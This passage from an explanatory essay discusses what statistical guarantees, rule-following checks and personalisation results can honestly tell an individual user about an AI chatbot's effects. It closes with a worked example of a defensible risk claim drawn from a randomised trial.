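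Barber and colleagues also consider groups made up of the people most similar to each patient, which may be what a patient has in mind. They show that useful guarantees are possible if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data, but not if it is too flexible. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) later derives the impossibility result in a new way, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes guarantees for groups as one of several partial ways around it.

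### A range for the effect on one person

The ranges so far have been for a person's outcome, whatever its cause. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) constructs ranges for the difference between a person's two potential outcomes.

For someone who took part in a trial, we know one of the two outcomes, with AI or without it. Suppose Clara scores 40 for loneliness after 14 days without AI. Using participants who kept their AI assistants, the researchers calculate a 95% range of 36 to 52 for the score she would have had with AI. The 95% range for the effect of giving up AI is then from −12 (40 − 52) to +4 (40 − 36), so giving it up could have made her anything from much less lonely to slightly lonelier.

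For someone outside the trial, both outcomes are missing. Suppose the ranges for Dan are 34 to 50 without AI and 36 to 52 with it. The effect could then be anything from 34 − 52 = −18 to 50 − 36 = +14. Each range needs 97.5% coverage so that both are right at least 95% of the time. Lei and Candès also propose calculating ranges for the participants first, then training a model to predict them for new people. The version that gives shorter ranges did well in their simulations but has no guarantee.

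In a randomised trial, the coverage guarantee holds without any assumption about how people respond, as long as new users come from the same population as the participants. With ordinary records, it holds only approximately, and only if the researchers have recorded everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They must also have a good model of either that choice or the outcome.

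The 95% is still an average over people. Lei and Candès admit that it "does not say much" about whether the range is valid for a patient with particular characteristics. It also isn't guaranteed among people with striking results, such as a range that excludes zero. If only 5% of people get such a range, all of those ranges could be wrong while the other 95% are right.

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the guarantee can be uninformative. In the earlier comparison between the chatbot's advice and no advice, the chatbot harmed at most 5% of users over 65 and spared at most 4% from harm, so it made no difference to at least 91%. A developer could tell every user over 65 that the advice has no effect on them and be right more than 90% of the time, even if the advice harmed 5% of them.

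Ranges are often wide for real questions. Lei and Candès tried their method on data modelled on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large randomised trial of a behavioural programme. They had to lower the coverage below 75% to find evidence that the programme helped particular people. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) aims for better ranges by assuming a relationship between a person's two outcomes, which no trial can check directly.

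### Rules that apply to everyone

A developer can avoid choosing a reference class by promising what the system will do instead of what will happen to people. The developer might promise that the chatbot will ask every user what other medicines they take before it discusses a dose. Each conversation shows whether the chatbot asked, so Ana can check her own chat history without deciding which other users resemble her.

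The developer also needs evidence that the chatbot will keep to the rule next time. If users have to fill in a list of medicines before they can ask about a dose, the developer can inspect the code that enforces this. If the language model has only been trained to ask, the developer has to test it in conversations. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, but only for conversations like the ones tested. Testing therefore still requires a reference class, made up of conversations instead of people.

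A chatbot can follow its rule perfectly and still harm someone. Ana might list all her medicines and still get bad advice. A stricter rule could send every question about medicines to a doctor. But if Ana notices signs of a bleed on Saturday and waits until Monday for an appointment, she may be worse off than if the chatbot had told her to go to hospital at once. Compared with that better answer, the chatbot harmed her by following its rule. Another chatbot could break the same rule by giving her good advice, without harming anyone.

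Some rules can guarantee that nobody is harmed. In the earlier investment example, Alice's assistant could make a trade that added $10 to whatever she would otherwise have got. If only money matters, this leaves every client better off, however unusual they are. We know this because we know exactly what the trade does. But the effects of medical advice depend on a person's body and decisions, so a developer can usually justify a rule about such advice only with evidence of how groups of people fare under that rule. Burri would justify rules of due care in the same way.

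### What "aligned with you" could mean

Developers may also want to claim that a system is aligned with a particular user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training on a single combined measure of many people's preferences loses the differences between them. For example, the same style can't suit both someone who likes formal answers and someone who likes casual ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal of personalisation as matching a model's output to one individual's preferences in content and style.

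But a claim of alignment with Ana could mean that the system follows her instructions, that it predicts what she would choose, or that it makes her life go better. A system can do one of these without doing the others. Suppose Aisha, the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, asks for a strict diet plan. A chatbot that writes one follows her instruction and may correctly predict that she would choose it over a gentler plan, but it may also help cause a relapse.

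The evidence that a system follows Ana's instructions is mostly in her conversations. She can compare what she asked for with what she got, and nobody needs to know how she would have fared without the system. But instructions leave a lot unsaid. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) argues that methods for training personalised models often copy superficial style and miss what the user intended. So a record of Ana's words alone isn't enough, and someone has to ask her what she meant.

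To show that a system predicts Ana's choices, a developer must test it on choices it wasn't trained on. Suppose it predicts 160 out of 200 correctly, which is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. This is unusually good evidence about one person, because the frequency comes entirely from Ana's own behaviour. The developer should also report the accuracy of predictions that ignore her. If the most popular option among all users matches her choice 78% of the time, the system has learned very little about Ana. And a system that predicts which recipes she likes may be bad at predicting which medical treatment she would want, just as Karl's other exams may be a poor guide to his result in Statistics.

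In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) fit answers to a user's general values instead of past choices. They describe each user with a Schwartz value profile, a standard record of how much someone cares about values such as security or achievement. For each question, their method selects the relevant values and adjusts the model to reflect them by changing its instructions, internal activity or training. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict and used 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey.

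Focusing on the relevant values worked better than giving the model the whole profile or the user's demographic details. The improvement also varied with the user's priorities, so a developer couldn't promise Ana the average gain across the 152 profiles, which is a marginal result. A better fit with users' values also doesn't show that they would choose the answers or benefit from them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) argues that evaluating personalisation in AI research assistants requires real users.

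The claim that a system makes Ana's life go better is causal, so the developer needs an alternative to compare the system with and a measure of how her life is going. Following advice is weak evidence of benefit. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed the advice they were given, but their wellbeing did not improve significantly in the long term. For something like mood, Ana could try a single-person trial like Ben's. For a decision she makes only once, such as whether to have an operation, the developer has to rely on what happened to other people. The developer also has to say who decides what counts as better, because Ana and her doctor might value an extra year of life differently.

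### A claim a developer could defend

An honest claim to a user should name the group behind the figures, the information used to place the user in that group, the alternative, the outcome, the period and the uncertainty. Suppose a developer randomly gives 7,000 users over 65 access to its chatbot's advice on medication and withholds it from another 7,000. Over 90 days, 350 people in the first group and 280 in the second have a serious adverse event. The developer could tell Ana:

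> In a randomised trial of 14,000 people over 65, 5% of those with access to this chatbot's medication advice had a serious adverse event within 90 days, compared with 4% of those without access. The difference was one percentage point (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 1.7). We chose these figures using only your age. Your other medicines, your medical history and whether you have asked a pharmacist could make your risk higher or lower. The figures are averages for people over 65 and do not show whether the advice would help you, harm you or make no difference.
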